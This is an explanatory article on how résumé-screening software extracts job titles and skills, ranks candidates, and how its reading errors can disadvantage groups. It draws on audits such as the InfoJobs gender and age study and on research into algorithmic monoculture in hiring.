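# Bias and fairness when hiring software reads and ranks candidates by job title and skills

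## How does hiring software turn a résumé into titles, skills and a rank?

Hiring software collects job applications, searches them and ranks the applicants for a recruiter. Companies such as Workday and Eightfold sell it to employers. Much of it relies on the job titles a person has held and the person's skills. The software finds both in the résumé, converts them into standard terms and compares the result with a vacancy. Employers use it largely because a single vacancy can attract hundreds of applications. *A Human Perspective to AI-based Candidate Screening* (Vásquez-Rodríguez, Audrin and colleagues) cites research that puts the average time a recruiter spends on a résumé at ten seconds.

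An applicant can lose a place on the list for different reasons. The software may misread résumés more or less at random, which can affect anyone. It may misread the résumés of one group, such as older workers, more often than those of other groups. It may also read every résumé correctly and still rank one group lower because fewer people in that group have what the employer wants. A recruiter cannot tell from the finished list which of these happened. To find out, someone has to follow a résumé through the processing.

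Suppose an applicant named Dana Keller has paid suppliers' invoices at a furniture company for six years. Her employer gave her the title "AP & Ledger Coordinator" (AP stands for accounts payable). She applies for a job titled "Accounts payable clerk". Her résumé includes the line "Closed the month in SAP and chased suppliers over wrong invoices". SAP is business software that many finance departments use.

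### From the file to labelled text

A résumé parser, the program that turns a résumé's text into fields, starts by copying the text out of the PDF or word-processor file. Keller used a two-column template, with employers and dates on the left and duties on the right. A parser that reads straight across the page will mix the columns and may attach her duties to the wrong job. Vásquez-Rodríguez and colleagues point out that the elaborate layouts applicants choose to catch a recruiter's eye are hard to parse automatically.

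The parser then labels sections such as work history, education and skills. Résumés contain few full sentences and many lists, so the parser has to rely on headings, position on the page and typical patterns, such as a year next to the name of a university. Accuracy varies with the type of information. In *JobMatchAI*, Vyas, Chakraborty and Gupta (2026) tested their own system's parser on 45 résumés. It found every education entry and reported none wrongly, but it scored only 0.64 on people's names, where 1 is perfect. Mistakes carry over to later stages. If the parser files Keller's current job under education, the rest of the software will treat her as having six years less experience.

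### ESCO and O*NET

The software needs a common vocabulary to compare Keller's words with the employer's. This comes from a taxonomy, a fixed list of occupations and skills with their synonyms and links. Two public taxonomies dominate the research, and vendors also build their own.

ESCO is the European Commission's classification of occupations and skills. It describes 3,039 occupations and 13,939 skills in 28 languages, and one of its intended uses is matching jobseekers to jobs. Each occupation has a preferred title, alternative titles and a set of linked skills. The Commission marks a skill as "essential" if people in the occupation usually need it regardless of employer or work context, and as "optional" otherwise. Revisions can add synonyms. Version 1.2 added 677 alternative labels and 96 "hidden" terms, which are used for searching but not displayed.

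The US Department of Labor sponsors the American counterpart, O*NET. O*NET's *Data Dictionary* (2026) counts 1,016 occupations in the February 2026 release. A separate file, *Job Titles*, links 54,269 everyday titles to standard occupations as of August 2026. The titles come from workers, professional associations, government agencies, employers' job postings and people who typed them into the Department's websites. The file was originally meant to improve keyword search on those sites. It had 57,543 rows in February, so at least 3,274 links disappeared within half a year. Whether a title links to a standard occupation can therefore depend on which release a vendor has installed.

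O*NET and ESCO describe skills at different levels of detail. O*NET rates each occupation on broad skills such as reading comprehension and active listening, and lists software products separately. ESCO's skill terms can be very narrow. Zhang and van der Goot (2025), in *NLPnorth @ TalentCLEF 2025*, give "analyse apple juice for cider production" as one of a cider master's skills.

The O*NET occupation that best fits Keller is "Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks". Its page shows ten sample titles, including the vacancy's title, "Accounts Payable Clerk", but not "AP & Ledger Coordinator".

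### Matching the title

Title normalisation assigns a title as written to one standard occupation. The simplest method is exact lookup, in which the software tidies the spelling and searches the taxonomy's titles and synonyms for the same string. If Keller's title is missing from the full list as well, the lookup returns nothing. This is common with research data. When Zhang and van der Goot tried to attach ESCO codes to the 2,619 English titles in one benchmark, they found codes for 591 and none for the other 77.4%. In Spanish and German, nearly 88% got no code. The benchmark titles are not a sample of real applicants' titles, so these figures indicate how much a fixed list can miss but don't estimate a failure rate in hiring.

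A classifier can handle titles that are not on the list because it learns from examples. Zhang and van der Goot trained one on pairs of titles. For each related pair, such as "cider master" and "cider maker", they added two unrelated pairs. The model estimates the probability that two titles are related, and this probability is used to rank the standard titles for any new title.

The third method uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, so that texts with similar meaning lie close together. The software computes an embedding for "AP & Ledger Coordinator", compares it with the stored embedding of every standard title and picks the nearest. Developers can train the embeddings for this purpose. In a batch of N matching pairs (u, v), the training procedure tries to make the following quantity small for each pair i:

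−log [ exp(sim(uᵢ, vᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(sim(uᵢ, vⱼ)) ]

Here sim is the cosine similarity, which is highest when two embeddings point in the same direction. The quantity shrinks when a title moves closer to its partner and further from the partners of the other titles in the batch. Developers can instead skip this training and use a large general-purpose model, with the instruction "Given a job title, find the most relevant job titles" in front of each title.

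Zhang and van der Goot compared these approaches by mean average precision (MAP). To compute average precision for one query, one goes down the ranked list, notes at each correct result the share of results so far that are correct, and averages those shares. If the only two correct titles are first and fourth, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 0.75. MAP is the mean over all queries. On test data in four languages, the classifier scored 0.44, the trained embeddings 0.48 and the instructed model 0.49. The instructed model needed no training but was about 14 times larger. On the English validation data, all three did worse on titles without an ESCO code, which exact lookup cannot match, than on titles in any of ESCO's major occupation groups.

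Failures are also easier to notice with exact lookup, which leaves a gap when it finds no match. A nearest-neighbour search always returns something, so if the word "coordinator" places Keller's title closest to logistics coordinators, the database will hold a wrong occupation that looks ordinary.

### Finding the skills

Skill extraction means finding the skills in a text and mapping them to standard terms. A word search will find a stated skill, such as "SAP" in Keller's résumé, but other skills have to be inferred. Closing a month's accounts, for example, normally involves reconciling them with the bank statements, but her résumé does not contain the word "reconciliation". Software can infer a skill by following links in a taxonomy, as JobMatchAI does when it connects Kubernetes, a program for managing software containers, with the skill "container orchestration". A language model can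 also infer a skill from the whole passage. An inferred skill may be something Keller can do but did not mention, or something she has never done.

Recall and precision measure how well an extractor works. Recall is the share of the skills in a résumé that the software finds, and precision is the share of the skills it reports that are actually in the résumé. If Keller's résumé shows ten skills and the software reports five, of which four are right, its recall is 4/10, or 40%, and its precision is 4/5, or 80%.

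Vásquez-Rodríguez and colleagues compared three kinds of extractor with human readers on 46 résumés from a graduate course in hospitality management. The readers were 41 students on the course. An average of about 2.5 students read each résumé, and the table pools their answers.

| Who or what extracted the skills | Distinct skills per résumé | Term for budgeting | Term for interviewing |
|---|---|---|---|
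| Human readers | 24.5 | budget management | interview experience |
| Taxonomy lookup | 12.8 | budget | (nothing) |
| Trained model | 36.0 | Estimated tender budget | Conducted face-to-face interviews with airport users |
| Language model | 49.7 | estimated tender budget | conducted face-to-face interviews |

A longer list of skills is not necessarily better, since the trained model also returned "my vision" and "degree" as skills, and the lookup returned "sports". The language model's answers came closest in overall meaning to the human readers' answers, though no system matched them closely on any résumé. That model, Mixtral 8x7B, is old by now, and a current one might well do better. The human answers are also an imperfect standard, since the researchers call the task extremely subjective.

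Developers also choose how to balance recall against precision. Vyas and colleagues had set their parser to report only the best-supported skill because they feared that false skills would spread through the taxonomy's links. Precision was 0.94, but recall was only 0.12. When they allowed three skills and added ESCO synonyms, precision fell to about 0.65 and recall rose to about 0.50. The final ranking improved slightly, from 0.791 to 0.817 on a scale that rewards good results near the top. They concluded that missed skills do more harm than false ones, which is plausible because later steps can discount a false skill but cannot restore a missing one. However, the benchmark was so small that the uncertainty around such scores spanned about 0.20, far more than the improvement.

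### The score, the filter and the list

Once titles and skills are in standard form, the software can compute a match score. Few developers publish their formula, but Vyas and colleagues do for JobMatchAI, which mainly ranks jobs for a jobseeker. The same arithmetic can rank jobseekers for a job. JobMatchAI gives each of six factors a value between 0 and 1, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results. The default weights are 0.35 for skills, 0.25 for experience, 0.15 for location, 0.10 for salary, 0.10 for the similarity of the two texts' embeddings and 0.05 for company preferences.

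The skill factor is the number of skills on both the employer's list and the candidate's, divided by the number of different skills on either, with a bonus for related skills. Suppose the vacancy lists five skills and the extractor found four in Keller's résumé, three of them on the employer's list. Without the bonus, the factor is 3/6, and skills contribute 0.35 × 0.50 = 0.175 to her score. If the extractor had also found a fourth skill from the employer's list, the factor would be 4/6 and the contribution 0.233. Missing that one skill lowers her score by almost 0.06 points, which can move her down many places when there are many candidates. The experience factor can also introduce errors, because a classifier first has to label a person as junior, mid-level or senior.

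JobMatchAI filters out any match that fails a fixed requirement, such as a minimum degree, a certificate or a visa condition, before it computes the final score. If the parser overlooked Keller's bookkeeping certificate and the employer requires one, she gets no rank. The people who pass appear in a list, sometimes with a written explanation. These explanations can be incomplete. Vyas and colleagues checked 95 explanations that a language model had written from the factor scores. None contained an unsupported claim, but 28 did not mention the factor that had contributed most.

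The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who pass a filter or reach the top of the list. If 200 women apply and 60 pass, their rate is 30%, and if 150 men apply and 75 pass, theirs is 50%. The impact ratio divides a group's rate by that of the group with the highest rate, here 30/50 or 0.6. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8, like this one, counts as a sign of adverse impact. The impact ratio measures only how applicants fare, so it can be 0.6 even if the parser made no mistakes. Recall and precision measure how well the software reads.

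### When a language model reads the whole résumé

The process described so far follows the older design, in which software compares terms extracted from the résumé with terms extracted from the vacancy. Gasco, Fabregat and colleagues (2026) argue in *TalentCLEF at CLEF2026* that this often overlooks how the terms relate to each other. A list containing "SAP" and "invoices" does not show whether Keller used the program daily for six years or saw it once in a course. A large language model can read the whole résumé and the whole vacancy and assess seniority, or evidence that someone has actually used a skill.

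TalentCLEF is a public competition in which research teams submit matching systems. *Overview of the TalentCLEF 2026* (Gasco, Fabregat and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 teams that ranked résumés for vacancies in English and Spanish. The test had 40 vacancies and 476 résumés in each language, and the organisers also checked whether gendered names and titles changed the rankings. Nearly all the systems worked in stages. A fast search by shared words or embeddings produced a first ranking, and in nine of the 12 systems a slower, more thorough method then re-ordered it. Four teams used a language model to re-order the résumés. The model can score each résumé separately or rank several together.

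Only two teams had a language model extract titles, skills or similar items before the search, and they came first and second. The winner, classum, with a MAP of 0.714, built profiles of skills and tasks from each document, then combined many embeddings with scores and orderings from language models. QTPride, second with 0.663, converted each document into structured fields and ranked the résumés by full text, work experience and position in ESCO's network of skills. The third team, bipboopbipboop, scored whole résumés with several models, then used a language model to decide the top places in a tournament. It scored 0.653, and the organisers' baseline scored 0.383.

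So the newer design has not replaced extraction, and the best system used both. It is less clear how much extraction contributed, because the systems differed in many other respects and the gap between second and third place was only 0.01. When the vacancies were in English and the résumés in Spanish, bipboopbipboop moved up to second and QTPride dropped to fourth. The organisers also generated the résumés from statistics on which skills go with which jobs, and this may favour systems that look for skills.

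QTPride and others combined several rankings using reciprocal rank fusion, which gives a résumé points for its place in each ranking and adds them up. In the version that Vyas and colleagues describe, place r earns 1/(60 + r), multiplied by a weight for the ranking. With equal weights, a candidate ranked fourth on two lists gets 2/64, or 0.0313, and finishes ahead of one ranked first on one list and tenth on the other, who gets 0.0307. A wrong occupation code that lowers Keller's place in one ranking can therefore lower her combined rank even if another ranking puts her first.

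The first search also matters because a language model can only re-order the résumés it receives. In JobMatchAI, the first hundred results after fusion contained 35% of the relevant documents, while keyword search alone found 57%. If Keller ranks 60th after the first search and the model re-orders only the top 50, it will never process the line about closing the month in SAP.

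## How does a reading error become a disadvantage for a group?

If software misreads Dana Keller's résumé, the error harms only her. A group is disadvantaged when such errors happen to its members more often than to other people, or harm them more. The harm depends on what the software got wrong and how the employer uses the result. An error leads to rejection if the employer uses the result to filter candidates, but in a ranked list it leads to a lower place, which may or may not matter.

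### Four kinds of error

The simplest error is a missed skill. A filter that requires the skill rejects Keller, while JobMatchAI's ranking formula lowers her score by almost 0.06 points, as in the earlier example.

Assigning the wrong occupation can do more damage. If the software files Keller's job under logistics, a filter that requires three years in accounting rejects her. In a ranked list, she can miss out on points for her experience and for any skills the software would have inferred from the right occupation.

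Software can also misjudge seniority. *Detecting Soft Skills in ML Engineering Roles CVs* (2026) covers 300 résumés from software engineers, data scientists and machine learning engineers. Its researchers used a language model to work out each person's experience, adding up job dates where the résumé gave no total, and counted anyone with five years or more as senior. Keller is senior by that rule. If a parser misread her start date by two years, she would count as junior, and a filter for senior staff would reject her. In JobMatchAI's ranking, Vyas and colleagues reduce the experience factor as the candidate's level moves away from the job's. The factor has a weight of 0.25, so cutting it from 1 to 0.5 would lower Keller's score by 0.125 points, about as much as two missed skills would.

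If the software wrongly adds a skill to a candidate's record, the candidate can pass a filter without having what the job requires. A false skill raises Keller's score as much as a real one would if it is on the employer's list, but otherwise it lowers her skill factor from 3/6 to 3/7 and her score by 0.025 points. False skills also harm other applicants. If five of the top 25 people on a list are there because of skills they don't have, they have pushed five others out of the top 25, even if the software read the others' résumés perfectly.

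A single extractor can often miss skills and also report false ones. On 100 résumés that two researchers labelled by hand, the system in *Detecting Soft Skills* missed about a quarter of the soft skills (recall of 0.74), and nearly a third of those it reported did not match the labels (precision of 0.69). An earlier version found more, with a recall of 0.84, but its precision was only 0.31.

Such averages don't show how much harm the errors do. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, argue that a parser with slightly lower average accuracy may be preferable if it rarely deletes mandatory qualifications. They also want software to record each claim about a candidate as supported, contradicted or unknown. Many filters use only yes or no, and if the software treats "not found" as "no", it records the candidate as lacking any qualification it failed to read.

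### How errors add up

In this hypothetical example, groups A and B each have 500 applicants, 200 of whom are qualified. The software's recall for each required skill is 0.90 in group A and 0.75 in group B. For simplicity, we assume that no unqualified applicant passes the filter.

If the vacancy requires one skill, 180 people from group A pass and 150 from group B. The selection rates are 36% and 30%, so the impact ratio is 0.83. If the vacancy requires more skills, the ratio depends on whether missing one of a person's skills makes the software more likely to miss another. If it doesn't, the errors are independent, the chance of finding all k skills is the recall raised to the power k, and the impact ratio is (0.75/0.90)ᵏ.

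| Required skills | Group A passes | Group B passes | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 150 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 162 | 113 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 146 | 84 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 118 | 47 | 0.40 |

The same parser can satisfy the four-fifths rule when a vacancy requires one skill but fail it when the vacancy requires two. An employer can widen the gap between two groups' selection rates by adding requirements, even if both groups meet them equally well.

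The errors may also occur together, so that the software misses either all of a person's required skills or none, as could happen if the parser failed on whole files. Then 180 people in one group and 150 in the other pass however many skills the vacancy requires, and the ratio stays at 0.83. Real errors probably fall in between, since a bad layout can hide every skill on a page but an unfamiliar term hides only one.

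*Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) showed that a process with several decisions can be unfair even if each decision counts as fair. Its definition of fairness allows qualified people in different groups to have slightly different chances, and these differences can multiply across decisions. In the paper's example, a qualified person in group A is 1.2 times as likely as one in group B to pass a check for one skill, but 1.73 times as likely to pass three such checks.

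The ratio looks better if we drop the assumption that no unqualified people pass the filter. If wrongly added skills let 30 unqualified people from each group through the three-skill filter, the totals become 176 and 114, and the ratio rises from 0.58 to 0.65, even though the number of qualified people from group B who pass stays the same.

### When recruiters open only the top of the list

Suppose 300 people apply, their scores are spread evenly between 0.40 and 0.90, and the recruiter opens the first 25 résumés. There are six applicants for every 0.01 points. With a score of 0.87, Keller ranks about 18th, and the recruiter reads her résumé. If the software misses one skill from the employer's list, her score falls to 0.812 and she ranks about 53rd. The same 35-place drop would push even the top candidate out of the first 25.

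A candidate's rank also depends on how the software reads everyone else. If all 300 applicants have a skill and the software misses it every time, their scores all drop by roughly the same amount and the order hardly changes. But a filter that required the skill would reject all of them.

A low rank matters less when there are few applicants. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, cite research on smaller applicant pools, where candidates ranked in the bottom half still reached the shortlist 18–31% of the time. In their own data, the average position attracted 2,404 applications, too many for recruiters to read.

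### Equal and unequal error rates

Suppose recall is 0.75 in both groups. With three required skills and independent errors, 84 qualified people pass in each group and the impact ratio is 1. Yet the filter rejects about 231 qualified people in total, compared with about 170 when it read group A's résumés more accurately. An employer could therefore remove the group difference by reading group A's résumés less accurately, but the filter would then reject about 61 more qualified people.

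Equal error rates also don't remove other differences between groups. If group B had only 150 qualified applicants, the impact ratio would be 0.75 whether the software missed no qualified people or missed the same share of them in both groups.

Error rates can differ between groups even if the software never processes anyone's sex, race or age. In *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation*, Forster, Autischer and colleagues (2026) warn that software can lose or distort parts of a résumé because of its layout, language, formatting or cultural conventions, and that a chatbot that asks applicants about their skills may record fewer skills for people who describe themselves cautiously or write in a second language. The paper proposes a framework and does not measure these effects, but a small calculation shows how they could arise.

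Suppose the software finds 95% of the skills that applicants name in standard terms and 55% of those described in other words. If group A uses standard terms for seven skills out of eight and group B for half, recall is 0.90 for group A and 0.75 for group B, as in the example above. Identical résumés would get identical results, and deleting names and birth dates would not change the results. If each applicant uses one style throughout, the missed skills tend to fall on the same people. With three required skills, 154 people in group A and 102 in group B then pass, a ratio of 0.66.

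This calculation matters only if groups write differently, which researchers have to measure. But wording could affect many of the skills the software detects. Of the 1,354 soft skills in the language model's output in *Detecting Soft Skills*, 1,007 came from descriptions of work rather than a skills section. The researchers also note that a longer résumé gives the software more chances to detect a skill.

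### One vendor, many employers

Derek Mobley, who is suing Workday, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using its screening features and was rejected every time (Strydom, 2026, *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*). The court has not decided whether the software discriminates, but a shared reading error could produce repeated rejections like these. If many employers use a parser that misreads Keller's job as a logistics job, she will face the same mistake at each of them, and further applications will help her less than she expects.

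When many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms, researchers call it "algorithmic monoculture". *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) analyses a model in which a single vendor sells a ranking and every firm that uses it gets the same order. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) hypothesises that sharing components can also make employers' decisions more alike, even if they don't share a whole system. A parser or a taxonomy would be such a component.

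Bommasani and colleagues studied real outcomes at pymetrics, a vendor that scores applicants by how they play online games. Their data cover about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Among people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation. The software rejected 41.8% of applications on average, so only about 3% of these people would have been rejected all four times if the decisions were independent. Among those who applied for ten positions, 4% got no recommendation. The researchers also reanalysed an experiment that sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. The share of applicants whom every company rejected in that experiment was about what independent decisions would produce.

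The pymetrics results come from games, so they don't show how often résumé software repeats a reading error. The researchers also had no separate measure of the applicants' quality, and some may have been poor candidates for every job they tried. But the software reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so a bad session could affect someone's applications for most of a year, much as a misread title in a stored profile could. Applying elsewhere would have helped, since every applicant got at least 52 recommendations when the researchers had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models. In a simulation of people applying more widely, applicants needed 25 applications to bring their risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

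Employers can configure the same hiring software differently, which can change the effect of a reading error but does not correct it. Workday told the court in November 2026 that each customer switches on and configures the disputed features, and that more than 11,500 organisations use its software, as Bot Mutiny reported in *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). If one employer filters by occupation and another gives it little weight, Keller's wrong occupation may keep her from getting the first job but not the second. But the software applies weights and filters after the parser has read a candidate's details, so employers all start from the same mistake unless they can change the parser or correct its output. In the pymetrics data, repeated rejection was still more common than chance would predict, even though employers shaped their models by choosing at least 50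 current employees as examples and only 42 models served more than one company.

Using different vendors may not solve the problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had 20 language models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, then simulated firms that had the same vacancy and each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If the rankings had been unrelated, the expected share would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Some of these applicants were probably poor fits for the job, but the models also tended to depart from human ratings in the same direction, especially the more accurate models. The models are now old, but this pattern gives little reason to expect that better ones will make more varied mistakes.

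Researchers disagree about whether repeated rejection is a distinct wrong. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) cites an argument by Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman that excluding the same people everywhere is unfair to them even if overall accuracy is high. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that a shared algorithm changes who is left without a job, but not how many people are. If three people compete for two jobs, one is left without a job whether or not the firms share a ranking. If the rankings are random, each person's risk is one in three either way.

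This is a good answer to the claim that shared software must increase unemployment, but it helps Keller less, because a parser that misreads her title does so every time, not at random. Who gets the jobs also matters to employers. In a second simulation by Kim and colleagues, each firm could hire only one person. The applicants with the highest human ratings were less likely to find a job when all firms shared one randomly chosen model than when they used different ones. However, those who did find jobs were more likely to get one they preferred, because the applicants the shared model favoured had several offers to choose from.

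Hedden and Raghavan find that whether sharing one algorithm is worse for groups than using a mixture depends on the biases of the available algorithms. If every algorithm puts some group at the very bottom, sharing one is certain to shut a group out, while a mixture might leave openings for every group. If none is that extreme, a shared algorithm cannot shut out a whole group, but a mixture still could by chance. They also see an advantage in sharing, because discrimination is easier to trace to one algorithm than to the interplay of many. Similarly, a vendor that corrected how its parser reads "AP & Ledger Coordinator" would fix the error for every employer that uses it.

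## Are job titles standardised equally well for everyone?

Checking whether software misreads one group's job titles more often than another's requires counting the errors in each group. InfoJobs, the leading job site in Spain, did this for its own title classifier, using real candidates' work histories. In the jobs tested, the classifier accepted a wrong title for women about 3.4 times as often as for men, although Quer, Via and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Analyzing bias and discrimination in an algorithmic hiring use case* that they saw no discrimination by gender.

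### How InfoJobs standardises titles

InfoJobs handled more than 125 million applications in 2022. It standardises the titles in job adverts and in candidates' work histories, and uses the results for search, job alerts, recommendations and matching résumés with vacancies. A misread title can therefore affect both which vacancies a person hears about and how she ranks.

The classifier is BERT, an early language model, which InfoJobs trained further on its own data. For each job in a work history, it computes a probability for every title on the company's list and picks the most probable one. InfoJobs accepts that title only if its probability is above a threshold. In the paper's example, a candidate wrote "Programmer" and an advert asked for a "Software Developer", and both became "Back End Developer".

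InfoJobs adapted its list from ESCO by hand, partly in response to users' feedback, and made sure that it contained the masculine and feminine forms of every title. Quer and colleagues partly attribute the equal treatment they found to these forms, but they report no test of the classifier without them.

The audit covers sex, age and the two combined, because the researchers understood EU data protection law to bar the company from storing any other sensitive attributes. To know the right title for each job without paying people to label the data, they kept only the jobs whose written title was identical to a title or synonym on the InfoJobs list. This left about 27,000 jobs, just over half the data.

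### Why the published gap is so small

| Group | Jobs tested | Right title accepted | Right title rejected | Wrong title accepted | Wrong title rejected | Share with a wrong title accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 12,316 | 12,230 | 3 | 61 | 22 | 0.5% |
| Women | 14,708 | 14,422 | 5 | 249 | 32 | 1.7% |
| Under 25 | 4,392 | 4,368 | 1 | 21 | 2 | 0.5% |
| 25–45 | 15,771 | 15,612 | 5 | 129 | 25 | 0.8% |
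| Over 45 | 6,862 | 6,672 | 3 | 160 | 27 | 2.3% |

Quer and colleagues relied mainly on the difference in true positive rates, which were 0.99975 for men and 0.99965 for women, a gap of 0.0001. But they calculated these rates only from jobs for which the classifier had picked the correct title, so the rates measure how rarely the threshold rejected a correct title. It almost never did so for either group. For men, it rejected 3 of 12,233.

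Recall in the usual sense, the share of all these jobs that end up with the right title, was 99.3% for men and 98.1% for women. This gap of about 1.2 percentage points is more than a hundred times the published one. It arose because the classifier's first choice was wrong for 0.7% of men's jobs and 1.9% of women's, and because the threshold then filtered out 27% of the men's wrong titles but only 11% of the women's.

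The paper also reports the balanced classification rate, which does take wrong titles into account. It averages the true positive rate and the true negative rate, which here is the share of wrong titles that the threshold rejects. The result is 0.632 for men and 0.557 for women, a difference of about 0.076. (The paper's final subtraction misprints the women's rate as 0.5917, but the printed difference is right.) Quer and colleagues found this measure hard to interpret and saw no significant difference in accuracy. They acknowledged a possible small bias in favour of men's titles but said it affected very few candidates.

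Women had 249 wrong titles, and would have had about 73 at the men's rate. These numbers are small, but a work history usually contains several jobs. If the errors were independent, a woman with five jobs would have an 8.2% chance of having at least one wrong title accepted, compared with 2.5% for a man.

### Do different occupations explain the gap?

Women and men hold different jobs, and some jobs are harder to classify than others, so Quer and colleagues also compared women and men within each job title. Their Granular Bias Measure is the share of men's jobs that the software classified correctly minus the share of women's. They reported it for six titles.

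| Title | Men's jobs classified correctly | Women's jobs classified correctly | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 54 of 54 | 45 of 45 | 0.00 |
| Sales agent | 55 of 57 | 45 of 51 | 0.08 |
| Purchasing manager | 50 of 53 | 51 of 54 | 0.00 |
| Administrative staff | 97 of 118 | 488 of 516 | −0.12 |
| Cashier | 57 of 61 | 418 of 424 | −0.05 |
| Resources director | 1 of 2 | 1 of 1 | −0.50 |

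Among sales agents, women's job titles were standardised correctly less often than men's, but the difference comes from so few jobs that it could be chance. Among administrative staff, men's titles were standardised correctly less often, at 82% against 95% for women, and this difference is less likely to be chance.

Administrative jobs also show how occupation could contribute to the overall gap. The software failed on 5.4% of women's administrative jobs, compared with 1.9% of all women's jobs. If the table uses the same data as the main results, administrative jobs made up 3.5% of women's entries and only 1.0% of men's. That larger share would raise women's average error rate, even though the software failed less often on their administrative jobs than on men's. Enough titles like this could produce the whole gap.

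Six titles are too few to check. A proper test would compare men and women within every title, then average the results using the same mix of occupations for both. Quer and colleagues write that almost all titles showed no bias and that the differences lay between −0.25 and 0.25. But a difference of 0.25 could mean the software classifies 95% of men's jobs correctly and 70% of women's. Some of the large differences are probably due to chance, such as the one for the three resources directors.

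A woman whose job the software misreads is no better off if the error is due to her occupation. But the cause matters to InfoJobs, which could fix errors on a difficult title by adding training examples for it. If the software instead misread women's entries more often than men's with the same titles, the company would have to find out how the entries differed.

### The results by age

The software accepted wrong titles for people over 45 nearly five times as often as for people under 25, yet Quer and colleagues singled out the under-25s as the group for which the model could improve. They had compared the classifier's probabilities across age groups with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and found that the youngest group differed from each of the other two. The test detects a difference but does not show which group it harms.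 The under-25s also had the lowest true negative rate, 0.087, but they had only 23 wrong titles, and the threshold stopped two of them.

The researchers suggest that young people's experience, such as internships, junior posts and private tutoring, differs from the typical jobs in ESCO. This is plausible but hard to test with their data, because the audit left out any job, such as an internship, whose title was not on the list. Young people may have done well in the test because it included only their more conventional jobs.

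### The half of the data without answers

This selection is the audit's main weakness, because a title spelled exactly as on the list is probably among the easiest to classify, as Zhang and van der Goot's results suggest. Langezaal, van den Broek and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Occupational Coding through Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, report that earlier tools for coding free-text job descriptions in health and survey research are 46–79% accurate on data that resemble their training data, but 17–26% accurate on data from elsewhere. These tools use other occupation lists and other kinds of text, but their lower accuracy compared with the 98–99% at InfoJobs suggests that the tested half was easy.

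The untested half could widen the gap or reverse it. Suppose the two halves are the same size and the software misreads 30% of men's titles and 33% of women's in the untested half. The overall gap would then be about 2.1 percentage points, not 1.2. If those two rates were swapped, men would be worse off overall by about 0.9 points.

The tested half of the jobs may also have covered men and women unequally. Quer and colleagues describe their data as 55% male and 45% female, but men account for only 46% of the jobs in the results. Unless the paper swapped the two figures, men's titles matched the list less often. If exactly half of all jobs had an answer, the audit tested about 41% of men's jobs and 60% of women's. It would then have left out more of the men's difficult titles, which could make the software look better for men than it is.

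Having people label the untested half would help, but they would not always agree. In the studies that Langezaal and colleagues cite, agreement between expert coders ranges from 42% to 71%, and the same coder may choose a different code on another day. The researchers' own system uses a language model to search an occupation list's definitions and examples before choosing a code. It matched the expert code for 42.6% of 36,062 job descriptions, while human coders agreed with each other on 51–56%. Auditors of difficult titles would therefore need several coders for each job. They would also have to check whether the coders disagree more about one group's jobs, because that disagreement would make the software's errors harder to establish.

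InfoJobs has since built a dashboard that tracks exposure, diversity and bias across job categories, according to WIDE+'s *Designing a responsible AI assisted hiring pipeline* (2025).

### An audit of a commercial parser

The hiring_cv_bias project examined a proprietary résumé parser. The auditors could see only the résumés that went in and the skills that came out (*Problem Statement*), so they had to create their own reference answers (*Pipeline*). They translated the résumés from Italian into English and searched them for patterns that indicate driving licences and languages. For job titles, they looked for exact ESCO titles and then used semantic similarity to catch paraphrases, such as "postal operator" for "postman".

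The project's *Results* page compares the parser's output with these answers.

| What the parser looked for | Precision | Recall | Recall, men | Recall, women | Recall, short résumés | Recall, long résumés |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job titles | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Languages | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Driving licences | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.38 |

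The auditors give the precision for licences as 0.83, but their counts give 0.72. The parser reported 2,332 licences, of which 1,689 were right by their method.

By these figures, the parser missed almost half of all job titles, but at similar rates for men and women. It missed slightly fewer of the women's titles, the opposite of the InfoJobs result. Recall also differed by no more than 0.03 between northern, central and southern regions.

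The title figures look far worse than those from InfoJobs, but InfoJobs classified titles that it already had, while this parser had to find them in the text of a résumé. The auditors' answers are also uncertain. If the parser correctly reported a title that ESCO lacks, their method could count it as an error, so the true precision may be higher than 0.34. If Dana Keller had written that she "trained the new office manager", a search for exact matches would find "office manager", and the audit would count a miss when the parser rightly left it out. Such mistakes could hide a difference between groups or create a false one.

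The parser reported a licence for short résumés only 0.75 times as often as for long ones, which is below the four-fifths threshold. It reported a language 1.19 times as often for short résumés. The auditors concluded that short résumés are at a disadvantage for licences and at an advantage for languages.

However, the parser's recall was higher for short résumés in both cases. It reported fewer licences in short résumés because fewer of them mention one. The published rates imply that, by the auditors' labels, roughly 30% of short résumés and 60% of long ones contain a licence. Licences show a smaller difference by sex, with a ratio of 0.88 for women, partly because the parser found a smaller share of women's licences (39%) than of men's (42%).

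### Jobs that the taxonomies cover poorly

Both audits used ESCO or a version of it to decide which titles were right, so they reveal little about jobs that ESCO lacks. When the European Commission (2021) compared ESCO with the national lists of eight countries, it found that ESCO lacked some ordinary occupations. These included "child care worker" and "lawyer", which were on all eight lists, as well as "chief operating officer", "street food vendor" and "bicycle courier". The Commission has since filled these gaps.

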